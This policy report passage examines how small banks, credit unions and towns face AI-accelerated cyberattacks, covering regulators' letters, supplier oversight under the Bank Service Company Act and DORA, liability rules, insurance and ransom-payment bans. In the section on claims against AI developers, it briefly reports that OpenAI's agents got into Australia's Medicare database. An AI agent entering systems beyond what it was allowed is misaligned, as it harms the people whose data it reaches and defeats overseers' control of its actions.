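APRA (2026), which supervises Australian banks, insurers and pension funds, reviewed large firms and shared the lessons with the rest in a letter. Much of the letter covers firms' own use of AI, and its request to map suppliers concerns AI services. But APRA also told firms to patch promptly and threatened enforcement against those that fail to control AI risks in proportion to their size. It found that boards relied too heavily on suppliers' presentations. A community bank's board could easily make the same mistake, since the supplier may be the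 only expert it hears from.

New York's financial regulator, NYDFS, oversees more than 3,000 institutions, including banks and credit unions, according to Cybersecurity Dive. It published two letters on the same day, one about frontier AI and one listing measures for periods of heightened threat. These measures include repairing internet-facing systems faster and testing backups. The regulator also advised firms to consider replacing outdated systems, according to Orrick's *NYDFS issues dual advisories on ‘frontier AI’ cybersecurity risks* (2026). The letters impose no new legal requirements, but Alvarez, Gaul and colleagues (2026), in *NYDFS Issues Two Industry Letters Addressing Heightened Cybersecurity Risks*, note that the regulator has a record of penalising firms that fall short of its expectations.

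New York's security regulation exempts the smallest firms from several of its requirements. The exemption applies to firms with fewer than 20 staff, less than $7.5 million in yearly revenue or less than $15 million in assets. These firms don't have to follow the rules on vulnerability management, the subject the May letters stress most, though they must still require a second login factor for remote access. The exemption saves them money, but it means the regulator is urging the least prepared firms to do something its own regulation doesn't require.

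Britain's FCA, Bank of England and Treasury warned that firms that had underinvested in basic security would become "progressively more exposed". They asked firms to consider the risk from systems that suppliers no longer support, and whether they have suitable insurance. They also suggested automated and AI-enabled defences. They said they were introducing no new expectations, and they offered no shorter list for a lender with one IT employee, which would have to decide alone which of the requests matter most.

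The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates financial regulators internationally. Its chair, Andrew Bailey, called for robust recovery plans and resilience among critical suppliers when he addressed finance ministers and central bank governors (FSB, 2026). He also asked governments to support the safe release of AI models, which no bank can arrange for itself. Infosecurity Magazine's *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks* also reports a warning that faster patching could cause new problems if testing and recovery do not keep up. Small banks have good reason to worry about this because they often have no spare system for testing patches.

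*ECB tells banks to speed tech fixes as AI shrinks the clock* (Pape, 2026) reports that the European Central Bank told banks in late May to speed up technology repairs, while American federal regulators had still set no formal expectations. The European Central Bank directly supervises only the larger eurozone banks, so small ones depend on their national supervisors to pass the message on. By October, three American regulators were asking banks whether they used Chinese AI models and whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems, according to *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026).

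Australia has done the most to follow its statement with practical help. In June and July, APRA and the markets regulator ASIC held nine meetings with more than 380 organisations of all sizes, including some of their suppliers. APRA and ASIC's *Resilience at Frontier AI Speed* (2026) reports that some larger firms shared knowledge and resources with smaller ones, and that the more advanced firms arranged workshops afterwards. Commonwealth Bank, one of the country's largest, had already said it would share knowledge with smaller lenders, according to Cyber Daily.

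Under Australian advice, a board should treat it as an urgent gap if it would be debating a key decision for the first time during an attack. This is the most useful Australian advice for a small bank, and it costs almost nothing to follow. With a one-page plan agreed in advance, staff at Cosmos Bank could have known to shut down international payments as well as card payments.

### The dispute over proportionality

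Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, argues in *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System* (Bowman, 2026) that oversight should suit a bank's size and complexity. Her reasons are that smaller banks have fewer resources and that guidance should not keep them from adopting new technology. She also wants supervisors to prioritize the problems that cause banks to fail. On 29 September she said that boards and managers should be active in preventing cyber incidents, but that supervision still had to be tailored, as reported in *Bowman: AI cyber threats need 'proactive risk management'* (Campbell, 2026).

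Compliance costs support this argument because much of the expense is the same for a bank of any size. Suppose a new rule costs every bank $100,000 a year. That is roughly 1% of a year's profit for the average community bank, which earned about $2.3 million in the second quarter of 2026. It is 20% for a bank that earns $500,000 a year and about 0.01% for the average larger bank.

Examinations also take up the time of the people who do the patching. According to the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, Bloomberg reported that regulators had paused some cyber examinations so that banks could deal with weaknesses that new AI models had exposed. If a bank's only IT employee would spend two weeks preparing for an examination, a short pause during a rush of urgent patches is sensible, but a long pause would leave nobody checking whether the employee had installed the patches.

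Critics fear this approach will make supervisors too slow to act. In August two federal regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the FDIC, told examiners to concentrate on material financial risks (Sanneh, 2026, *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures*). In October Elizabeth Warren, the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, asked regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder to issue and escalate criticism of a bank. She warned that these policies could obstruct the oversight needed to keep up with AI, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*.

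A focus on bank failure could miss much of the harm from cyberattacks. The data theft at Marquis, for example, hurt customers but did not cause the banks that had hired the company to fail. An examiner who had to show a threat to a bank's finances might have struggled to justify a criticism before the theft.

Critics also argue that attackers and problems in shared systems can affect banks of any size. Participants in the Australian meetings observed that the least prepared parts of the financial system can limit the resilience of the rest. The New York Fed simulation supports this mainly for shared suppliers, since an attack on small American banks alone seldom impaired a large one. A small bank's customers can still lose money or access to their wages, even if the attack barely affects the rest of the system.

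The two sides agree on more than their language suggests. In the September remarks, Bowman recommended an up-to-date list of equipment, a second login factor that resists phishing, tight control of accounts and reliable patching. New York's regulator recommends several of the same measures. They disagree mainly about how readily examiners should be able to insist on them. ICBA's *Fed’s Bowman says AI regulations should be tailored to bank size, risk* (2026) quotes Bowman's July remark that rules for large institutions are "not appropriate" for smaller ones, but that remark was about banks' own use of AI and has little bearing on defence against attackers.

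Supervisors could reasonably fit paperwork and the length of examinations to a bank's size while requiring a few basic protections at every bank. A bank with 12 employees doesn't need a 90-page risk assessment, but a stolen password is as useful to a thief there as at a large bank. Supervision of a supplier should depend more on the number and importance of its clients than on its own size, so a processor with 50 employees and 300 client banks deserves close attention.

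### Two laws that reach suppliers

Under the Bank Service Company Act of 1962, American supervisors can oversee an outside company's work for a bank as if the bank were doing it. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, sets security rules for financial firms and puts the technology suppliers most important to the EU's financial sector under direct oversight.

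| | Bank Service Company Act | DORA |
|---|---|---|
| Which suppliers supervisors can oversee directly | Those that do certain banking work, with no minimum size | Those that EU authorities designate as critical |
| What supervisors can do | Examine the work as if the bank did it | Inspect, recommend changes and fine a supplier that refuses to cooperate |
| Important gap | Suppliers that serve only credit unions | Suppliers that work in one country for firms active only there |

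The American law covers tasks such as bookkeeping, posting deposits and preparing statements, which are a core processor's main business. A bank must notify its regulator within 30 days of hiring such a company. Regulators choose which suppliers to examine based on risk, and they can press suppliers to fix problems. In 2013, three regulators reached a formal agreement with the core processor Jack Henry to improve its disaster recovery, after Hurricane Sandy disrupted one of its centres.

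A supplier's client banks can ask for the regulators' report on it, but a bank that is still choosing a supplier cannot see the report. Anderson and Moore's used-car problem, in which buyers can't judge quality before they buy, therefore persists even when regulators have already examined the supplier. Regulators could reduce the problem by giving a bank a short summary of the report before it signs a contract, without the technical details that could help attackers.

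Credit unions have weaker protection. Their federal supervisor had temporary authority to examine suppliers before the year 2000 computer changeover, but that authority expired at the end of 2001. Congress had not restored it when ransomware hit the supplier Ongoing Operations in 2023, so the supervisor could question each credit union about the company but could not examine the company on its own authority.

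American suppliers must also notify client banks as soon as possible about an incident that seriously disrupts their services for four hours or more. The rule is designed for outages and may not cover a thief who copies customer records without interrupting service, so a bank's contract should require the supplier to report data theft.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) applies to most EU banks. Firms must assess cyber threats, prepare for attacks and, in some cases, hire testers to imitate real attackers (Linklaters, 2026). The law exempts some very small institutions, such as pension funds with no more than 15 members, and lets governments exclude certain others, including Ireland's credit unions. It also lightens some duties for firms with fewer than ten employees and no more than €2 million in turnover or assets. Ordinary small banks get no general exemption, but they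 may apply the rules in proportion to their size and risks.

DORA helps small banks most through its rules on supplier contracts. A contract for an important service must let the bank and its supervisor inspect the supplier. Many of the American banks in the survey Pape reported had no such right. A small European bank may still lack the staff to inspect a supplier, but several banks can share the cost of one audit.

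To decide which suppliers are critical, EU authorities consider how many financial firms depend on them, how important those firms are and how hard the suppliers would be to replace. One screening threshold is that 10% of all firms of a given type depend on the supplier. In November 2025 the authorities named 19 critical suppliers, including Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud businesses and the banking technology company FIS.

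The exemptions leave some companies that matter greatly to small banks outside EU oversight. A processor whose only clients are 300 local banks in one country would be exempt even if all of them depended on it. So would a supplier that belongs to a group of savings or cooperative banks and works mainly for them. National supervisors can still inspect such companies through their client banks.

European overseers can recommend changes but cannot order a critical supplier to make them. As a last resort, national supervisors can make banks suspend their use of the supplier. That threat may work against a supplier of an optional service, but it is less believable against a core processor, because a small bank could not run its accounts without one.

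### Korea's plan for chief executives and boards

Supervisors can also put pressure on the people who run a bank. After the autumn breaches, South Korea's Financial Services Commission said it planned measures to hold chief executives and boards more accountable, Park reported on 14 October. The announcement included no penalties or starting date.

Korea already has a basis for such a reform. Since January 2025, its banks have had to file a document naming the executive responsible for each area of risk, and smaller firms have later deadlines. The law firm Linklaters expects European regulators to use existing resilience rules to hold senior managers responsible for their preparations.

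Personal accountability could reduce the externality that Anderson and Moore described, since an executive who might lose a job over a breach has more reason to pay for security. But a small bank's chief executive cannot patch a flaw in the core processor's systems. It would be fairer to judge the executive on whether the bank asked the processor about the flaw, recorded the answer and had another way to make payments. Hiding a breach should also carry a much larger penalty than suffering one, or executives will be tempted to keep quiet.

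### Towns have no such supervisor

No American authority examines the security of a whole town government the way bank supervisors examine banks, though there are partial substitutes. The FBI requires police departments that use its criminal records to meet a security policy, and auditors check the departments' compliance every three years. New York's state comptroller audits some local governments' computer systems but mostly recommends changes rather than ordering them.

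In March 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency told states to check cybersecurity when they inspected public water systems. Missouri, Arkansas and Iowa sued, and the agency withdrew the requirement that October. Water operators had no equivalent federal inspection when the 2026 attacks reached nine states.

The hypothetical town can therefore run an unsupported billing program for years without anyone ordering it to isolate the program. Supervising local governments the way banks are supervised would be expensive. The country would need about 1,500 examiners if they spent five days at each of its 91,438 local governments every 18 months and each could do 200 days of such work a year. A bank supervisor can also threaten to remove a bank's managers or close the bank, but a state can hardly close a town, and the town's residents would pay any fine.

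Supervising the towns' suppliers looks more practical. No authority routinely examines the company that makes a billing program for hundreds of towns, or the service firm with remote access to 60 town halls. A state could require suppliers to accept examinations and report breaches promptly as a condition of selling to its local governments. In one visit to the service firm, examiners could check the remote connections to all 60 towns, including those that never answered an offer of free help.

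## Liability, insurance and ransom rules

A state that inspected its towns' suppliers would still miss some weaknesses, and attackers could exploit them. The rules on who pays for the resulting damage affect how hard each party tries to prevent it.

### Who pays now

In the United States, the answer depends on what the attackers took and from whom.

| Loss | Who usually pays | What can change that |
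|---|---|---|
| Money from a consumer's account | The bank | The consumer reports the theft late |
| Money from a business's or town's account | The bank, or the customer if the bank's security was reasonable | A court's view of that security |
| Business lost when a core processor fails | Each bank and its customers | A contract that makes the processor pay more |
| Residents' stolen tax records | The residents | A successful claim against the town or its supplier |
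| The cost of rebuilding a town's computers | Taxpayers | Insurance |

Software makers are missing from the middle column because their licence terms usually exclude or limit liability for flaws. Murphy and Stone note that companies that lose data are also rarely liable for the harm to people whose email addresses or card numbers leak, which is another example of the externality problem.

### Stolen payments and the Patco case

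The federal Electronic Fund Transfer Act protects consumers well. Someone whose lost bank card is used by a thief is liable for at most $50 if they tell the bank within two business days of noticing the card is gone, and at most $500 if they take longer. The main danger is ignoring bank statements. A consumer who doesn't report a theft within 60 days of the statement that shows it can lose whatever the thief takes after those 60 days. The act generally doesn't help people who were tricked into sending the money themselves.

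Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a set of commercial rules that the states have adopted, applies to businesses and to the hypothetical town, since it isn't a consumer. The bank bears the loss from an unauthorised transfer unless it proves that it had agreed a "commercially reasonable" security procedure with the customer, followed it and acted in good faith. If it does, the customer bears the loss, unless the customer can prove that the thief didn't get in through the customer's own staff, computers or information.

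The leading case involved a community bank in Maine. In May 2009, thieves used the password and security answers of an employee at Patco, a small construction company, to take $588,851 from the company's account in six withdrawals over seven days. The bank blocked or recovered $243,407, so Patco lost $345,444.

The bank's system had given the first fraudulent payment a risk score of 790 out of 1,000, while Patco's payments normally scored between 10 and 214. The payment came from an unfamiliar computer and went to people Patco had never paid. But nobody at the bank read the scores or called Patco. The company found out six days later, when one of its owners received a letter about payments that had bounced because the account numbers were wrong.

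The bank had also weakened its security with a change meant to strengthen it. It originally asked customers their security questions only for risky transactions or those above $100,000. In 2008 it cut that threshold to $1, so Patco's staff had to type the answers every time they made a payment. This gave any malware recording their keystrokes many more chances to capture the answers.

In *Patco Constr. Co., Inc. v. People's United Bank* (2012), the First Circuit ruled that these failures, taken together, made the bank's security commercially unreasonable. It was the first federal appeals court to reject a bank's defence of this kind, according to Proskauer's *Door to Increased Liability for Banks Opened by U.S. Court of Appeals*. The court did not decide what responsibilities Patco itself had. The bank later settled by repaying the missing money with interest.

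A bank can also lose in court because it ignored warning signs. *Bank Might Bear Loss for Fraudulent Money Transfers Initiated From Its Website*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, describes a Michigan case in which the court found that Comerica had not acted in good faith when it approved suspicious transfers. But in 2014 another appeals court sided with a bank against a Missouri company that lost $440,000 after turning down a system that required two employees to approve each payment. A town that refuses the same system because only one clerk works on Fridays could lose its right to a refund.

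Under Article 4A, courts judge whether a bank's security was reasonable by considering the customer's usual payments and the procedures that similar banks use. They don't require the best security available, so the standard may lag behind attackers. If most small banks review suspicious payments the next morning, a court might well find that practice reasonable even when AI agents can finish a theft in a few hours.

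### Contract caps and government immunity

Patco's contract limited the bank's liability to gross negligence and capped it at six months of fees. These limits did not defeat Patco's claim, because parties generally can't contract out of Article 4A's rules on who bears a loss.

A small bank has no such protection when it signs a contract with its core processor. For example, if it pays $20,000 a month and the contract caps damages at a year's fees, it can recover at most $240,000. If the processor's failure costs the bank $1 million, the bank has to cover the remaining $760,000. A large bank can bargain for a higher cap, but a small one often has to accept the standard contract.

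Residents who want to sue a town face a different obstacle, because state laws give local governments immunity from many claims. In Ohio, towns are generally immune when they carry out governmental functions but can be liable for negligence when they run a utility. Residents might therefore be able to sue over data leaked from the water-billing program, but probably not over data leaked from the tax office.

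### Putting liability on the cheapest preventer

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the law should generally place the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided the accident most cheaply. That party then has a reason to compare the cost of prevention with the harm.

Suppose 300 banks use the same software, which they will replace in a year. A flaw in it is expected to cost each bank $4,000 before then. A bank could work around the flaw for $5,000, and the supplier could fix it for everyone for $200,000. No bank uses the workaround, because it costs more than the expected loss. If the banks bear the losses, the supplier doesn't fix the flaw, even though the expected losses total $1.2 million. If the supplier is liable, it spends $200,000 to avoid an expected $1.2 million in losses. It may pass the cost of the fix on to the banks, but that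 comes to only $667 each.

The banks could also split the cost of the fix. Any 50 of them would break even by doing so, but each would rather let the others pay.

A contract that caps a supplier's liability can remove its incentive to fix a flaw. In this example, the supplier fixes the flaw only if it expects to owe each bank more than $667 on average. If the cap lowers that average to $500, the supplier expects to owe $150,000 in total, which is less than the fix would cost, so it leaves the flaw alone.

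Liability also works poorly if the supplier can't afford to pay. Suppose the $4,000 represents a 1% chance of an attack that costs every bank $400,000. The banks would lose $120 million in total, but a supplier worth $10 million can't lose more than that. Its expected loss is therefore only $100,000, which is half the price of the fix. Requiring the supplier to carry enough insurance to cover the whole loss would help, because the insurer would charge far more until the supplier fixed the flaw.

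The party that can prevent a loss most cheaply can also change. Before a patch exists, only the supplier can remove the flaw. Afterwards, a bank that runs the software on its own servers may be able to install the patch in an hour, but it would have less reason to do so if the supplier still had to pay for all losses. A sensible rule would make the supplier liable until it has released a patch and customers have had a reasonable time to install it.

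### What European law asks of software makers

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It counts software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. A maker can be liable for failing to supply a security update, and the fact that a hacker exploited the flaw doesn't reduce what it owes.

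The directive will do little for small institutions, because only individuals can claim under it. They can claim for injury, damage to private property, and the destruction or corruption of data they don't use for work. A bank can't claim for stolen money, and a town can't claim for the cost of rebuilding its computers, so the supplier in the example would owe the 300 banks nothing under the directive. The directive also doesn't cover products already on the market, including fifteen-year-old billing programs, unless the maker substantially modifies them.

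The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is more useful to them because it imposes duties on makers before anyone suffers a loss. Since 11 September 2026, makers have had to alert the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product. From 11 December 2027, new products must have no known exploitable flaws when they go on sale, and makers must provide security updates, usually for at least five years. A company that breaks the main rules can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

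American towns may benefit too, since a manufacturer that sells the same firewall in Ohio and Germany is unlikely to limit updates to its German customers. But the act mostly covers products rather than services that a supplier hosts, so it won't apply to much of what a core processor does.

The United States has no comparable federal law. The Biden administration proposed in 2023 to make software companies liable for careless security, but Congress did not adopt the idea.

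### Safe harbours

Some American states have instead offered organisations protection from lawsuits if they meet a security standard. Under Ohio's 2018 law, a business can defend itself against a negligence claim over a data breach by showing that its security programme reasonably conformed to a recognised framework. Banks can use the defence by complying with federal security rules that examiners already require them to follow.

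Texas has a narrower law, in force since 1 September 2025. It applies to businesses with fewer than 250 employees and protects them only from exemplary damages (Texas Legislature, 2025), which courts add to punish a defendant. The requirements increase with size, from basic measures such as password rules and staff training for a business with fewer than 20 employees to a full cybersecurity framework for one with 100 or more.

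More small businesses may need protection from liability for data breaches. Workplace Privacy Report's *Texas Enacts Liability Shield From Punitive Damages for Certain Small Businesses* (2025) notes that lawyers have begun to bring class actions against small and midsize firms, even over breaches that affected relatively few people. But the Texas law probably won't save these firms much. It covers only punitive damages, so if a court awards customers $200,000 in compensation, the business still owes all of it. Texas courts can award punitive damages only for fraud, malice or gross negligence, and a business with a sound security programme was already unlikely to be found liable for those. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Texas Provides Small Businesses with Limited Immunity for Some Data Breaches* also concludes that the law does little to change businesses' risks, and notes that it doesn't define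 which businesses are "in" Texas. The law firm would have preferred a broader shield.

A broad liability shield leaves customers with losses that the business might have prevented. In 2024 Florida's governor vetoed a bill that would have protected both companies and local governments, partly out of concern that consumers would have too little recourse. There seems to be no study of whether safe harbours have reduced breaches in any state.

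### Claims against AI developers

No bank or town appears to have won damages from an AI developer because a criminal used its model in an attack. The victim would first have to prove which model the attacker used, and the evidence from South Korea, India and Latin America shows that this is difficult. It would then have to persuade a court that the developer is liable for a crime someone else committed, and that better safeguards would have stopped the attack.

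New laws have not made this much easier. The European Commission withdrew its proposal for a separate AI liability directive in 2025. California's law on frontier models, passed the same year, lets the state's attorney general seek penalties but doesn't itself give victims a right to sue.

The cheapest-preventer principle supports liability in some of these cases. A company that runs a model on its own computers can watch for suspicious requests and close the accounts that send them, which costs much less than improving security at every possible target. It cannot do this once criminals have downloaded a model and run it themselves. Liability for downloadable models might persuade some developers not to release the most dangerous ones, but a town would struggle to collect damages from a foreign developer.

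The case for liability is stronger when the developer's own agents cause the damage, as they did when OpenAI's agents got into Australia's Medicare database. The developer chose the task, controlled the computers and could have cut the connection. Since no outside criminal is involved, the victim has much less to prove.

### Whether penalties would help a poor town

A fine can persuade a company to spend more on security if the company has money and can choose how to use it. A poor town may have no money for security and nobody it could hire to do the work.

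Monitoring the hypothetical town's 40 computers would cost about $9,400 a year at Tennessee's maximum price. Suppose the town has a one in 80 chance of a ransomware attack each year, roughly the average that Minnesota's figures suggest, and monitoring halves that chance. A $100,000 fine for each attack would then make monitoring worth only $625 a year more to the town. The fine would have to be about $1.5 million, or $300 per resident, to justify the expense by itself. A $100,000 fine after an attack would also cost the town as much as ten years of monitoring.

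To avoid this problem, Britain's data protection regulator has generally given public bodies reprimands instead of large fines since 2022. In 2024, for example, it fined Northern Ireland's police £750,000 for accidentally publishing details of their staff. Under its usual approach, the fine would have been £5.6 million.

Fines might help with duties that cost almost nothing, such as reporting an attack or closing a former employee's account. For duties that need money or skilled staff, an order to fix the problem by a certain date, with a grant to pay for it, is more likely than a fine to make a town safer.

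### What insurers cover

Insurance protects a small institution from a loss that it couldn't survive, but many policies cover much less than the figure on the front page. They often set a lower limit for payments that staff were tricked into making. The average fraudulent wire transfer in At-Bay's data is $286,000. If a town lost that much and its policy had a $100,000 limit for such payments, it would still have to find $186,000.

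Some insurers also pay less when attackers exploit a flaw that the customer left unpatched. Under one Chubb clause, the customer has 45 days to install a patch, after which the insurer's share of the loss falls in steps. That is longer than the 14 days in the British survey, but the clause could still reduce the payout to a town that waits months for its service firm to install patches, or whose billing program no longer receives them.

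Wrong answers on an insurance application can be even more expensive. In 2022 the insurer Travelers sued to cancel the policy of an Illinois electronics manufacturer after a ransomware attack. The company had stated that a second login factor protected its systems, but according to Travelers, only the firewall had this protection. The company agreed to give up its coverage. A town that has protected 39 of its 40 accounts should therefore say so on the form, even if that raises the premium.

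Banks also buy insurance against theft, but some small ones have had to go to court to collect on it. At the State Bank of Bellingham in Minnesota, which had five employees, large transfers required the tokens and passwords of two people. One evening in 2011, an employee used both sets to make a payment, then left the tokens in the computer and went home. Thieves who had infected the machine sent $485,000 to Poland overnight. The insurer refused to pay because of the employee's carelessness, but in 2016 an appeals court ruled that the thieves were the main cause of the loss and the policy covered it.

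Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use standard forms to exclude claims over generative AI from general liability policies. These exclusions mainly matter to institutions that use AI themselves, for example if a town's chatbot gives a resident harmful advice. Cyber policies, by contrast, usually cover an intrusion whether or not the attacker used AI, and in 2024 the insurer Coalition added wording to confirm this. There seem to be no public figures on how much insurers have changed small institutions' terms since Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April.

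Insurers worry most about attacks that hit many customers at once. A company that insures all 300 banks in the earlier example would pay an average of $1.2 million a year. If the attacks were unrelated, it would pay a few claims in most years. If the banks shared a flaw, it would pay nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $120 million in the other, so it would have to hold far more money in reserve or limit what it covers.

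Governments could insure part of that risk. CyberScoop reported in 2026 that the US Treasury had asked for comments on changing its terrorism insurance programme to address cyber losses. The existing programme covers only attacks that the Treasury certifies as terrorism, so it does little for victims of ordinary ransomware. Government insurance would also weaken suppliers' incentive to fix shared flaws unless they still had to pay part of the loss.

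### Bans on paying ransoms

North Carolina became the first US state to forbid public bodies from paying ransoms, followed by Florida in 2022. In December 2026 the British government announced a similar ban, which it plans to include in its National Security Bill.

| | North Carolina | Florida | UK plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities, counties or councils | Cannot pay | Cannot pay | Could not pay |
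| Schools | Cannot pay | Not covered | Could not pay |
| Private operators of critical infrastructure | Not covered | Not covered | Could not pay |
| Contact with the criminals | Forbidden | Allowed | Not mentioned in the announcement |

The Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* (2026) calls the British ransomware plan the first of its kind. The plan is new mainly because it covers private infrastructure companies. The government will also spend £90 million to help small and medium-sized businesses with security. According to Martin's *UK moves forward on ransomware ban, waters down reporting requirements* (2026), medium and large organisations will have to report ransomware attacks within 72 hours. The government dropped an earlier proposal that would have let officials review other victims' payments in advance.

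Supporters of a ban on ransom payments argue that criminals will stop attacking organisations that can't pay. Officials in North Carolina also told The Record (*An inside look into states’ efforts to ban gov’t ransomware payments*, 2022) that a ban spares victims from deciding whether to pay in the middle of an attack.

So far nobody has shown that these bans deter attacks. Ransomware hit a North Carolina state university in April 2022, according to Hunton's *North Carolina Becomes First State to Prohibit Public Entities from Paying Ransoms*, but one attack can't show whether the ban reduced the number of attacks. Quinn reports that 60% of respondents to Britain's consultation thought a ban could deter criminals, but this is only opinion, and the consultation drew just 273 responses (UK Government).

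The Home Office's *Ransomware consultation options assessment* (2025) estimates the measurable costs of a ban on ransom payments at £2.1 million over ten years but puts no monetary value on the benefits. Preventing one attack like the one on Redcar and Cleveland council in 2020, which cost the council about £8.7 million, would save about four times that amount. But the £2.1 million excludes any extra cost of recovering without paying, on which the Home Office found mixed evidence.

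The Home Office also considers it unlikely that criminals would switch to private companies, because they choose victims opportunistically. This undermines its case for the ban, since criminals who care so little who their victims are probably won't avoid councils either. Jamie MacColl, a researcher at the defence think tank RUSI, made a similar point in its *Businesses banned from paying hackers’ ransoms to target cybercrime* (2025), and thought that only a ban on all payments would make criminals take notice.

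Criminals may also not know whom the ban covers. The British government won't publish a list of the infrastructure companies included, and it did not answer Martin's question about how the ban would deter attackers who can't tell which companies it covers. This objection is weaker for councils, since anyone can recognise a council's website.

Cheaper attacks make it harder for a ban on ransom payments to deter criminals. At the 72% payment rate that Sophos found among state and local governments, a successful attack with a $100,000 demand earns criminals $72,000 on average. If a ban cut the payment rate to 10%, that average would fall to $10,000. If one attempt in 50 succeeds and each attempt costs $500, criminals spend $25,000 per successful attack, so the ban would make attacks unprofitable. But if AI cuts the cost of an attempt to $50, they spend only $2,500 per success, and attacks remain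 profitable even before criminals sell any stolen data. A ban therefore has to stop nearly all payments to deter the cheapest attacks.

Criminals may have a reason to keep attacking places that ban ransom payments. Brett Callow, then an analyst at the security company Emsisoft, told The Record that other states would copy the bans if the attacks stopped. Allan Liska of Recorded Future, which owns The Record, warned that a victim that pays secretly gives criminals something new to blackmail it with.

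A good test would compare attacks on North Carolina's local governments with those in neighbouring states, before and after the ban. Researchers couldn't rely on the criminals' leak sites, which often leave out victims who pay quickly. For example, if 20 towns suffer attacks and 14 pay at once, the sites may list six. If a ban cuts attacks to 12 and nobody pays, the sites may list all 12, so the count would double even though attacks had fallen by 40%.

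A ban on ransom payments can be hard on a town with no working backups, whether or not it deters criminals. The town may lose its records for good, or have to run its emergency dispatch on paper for weeks. Liska called the American bans "all stick and no carrot" because they came without money for better security. The law firm Connell Foley also criticised North Carolina's ban on contact, since talking to the criminals can help a victim learn what they took and give it time to secure its network. A state can easily allow contact while still banning payment.

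Experts have not agreed on whether to ban ransom payments. According to StateScoop, the Ransomware Task Force, an expert group with White House support, wanted to discourage them but couldn't agree on a ban. Ohio compromised in 2025 by letting local governments pay only if their elected council or board votes publicly that paying is in the community's interest. Governments can still pay when lives are at risk, though a council may need to meet at short notice. A ban would be much easier for the hypothetical town to cope with if the state first paid for an offline backup and sent someone to check that it worked.
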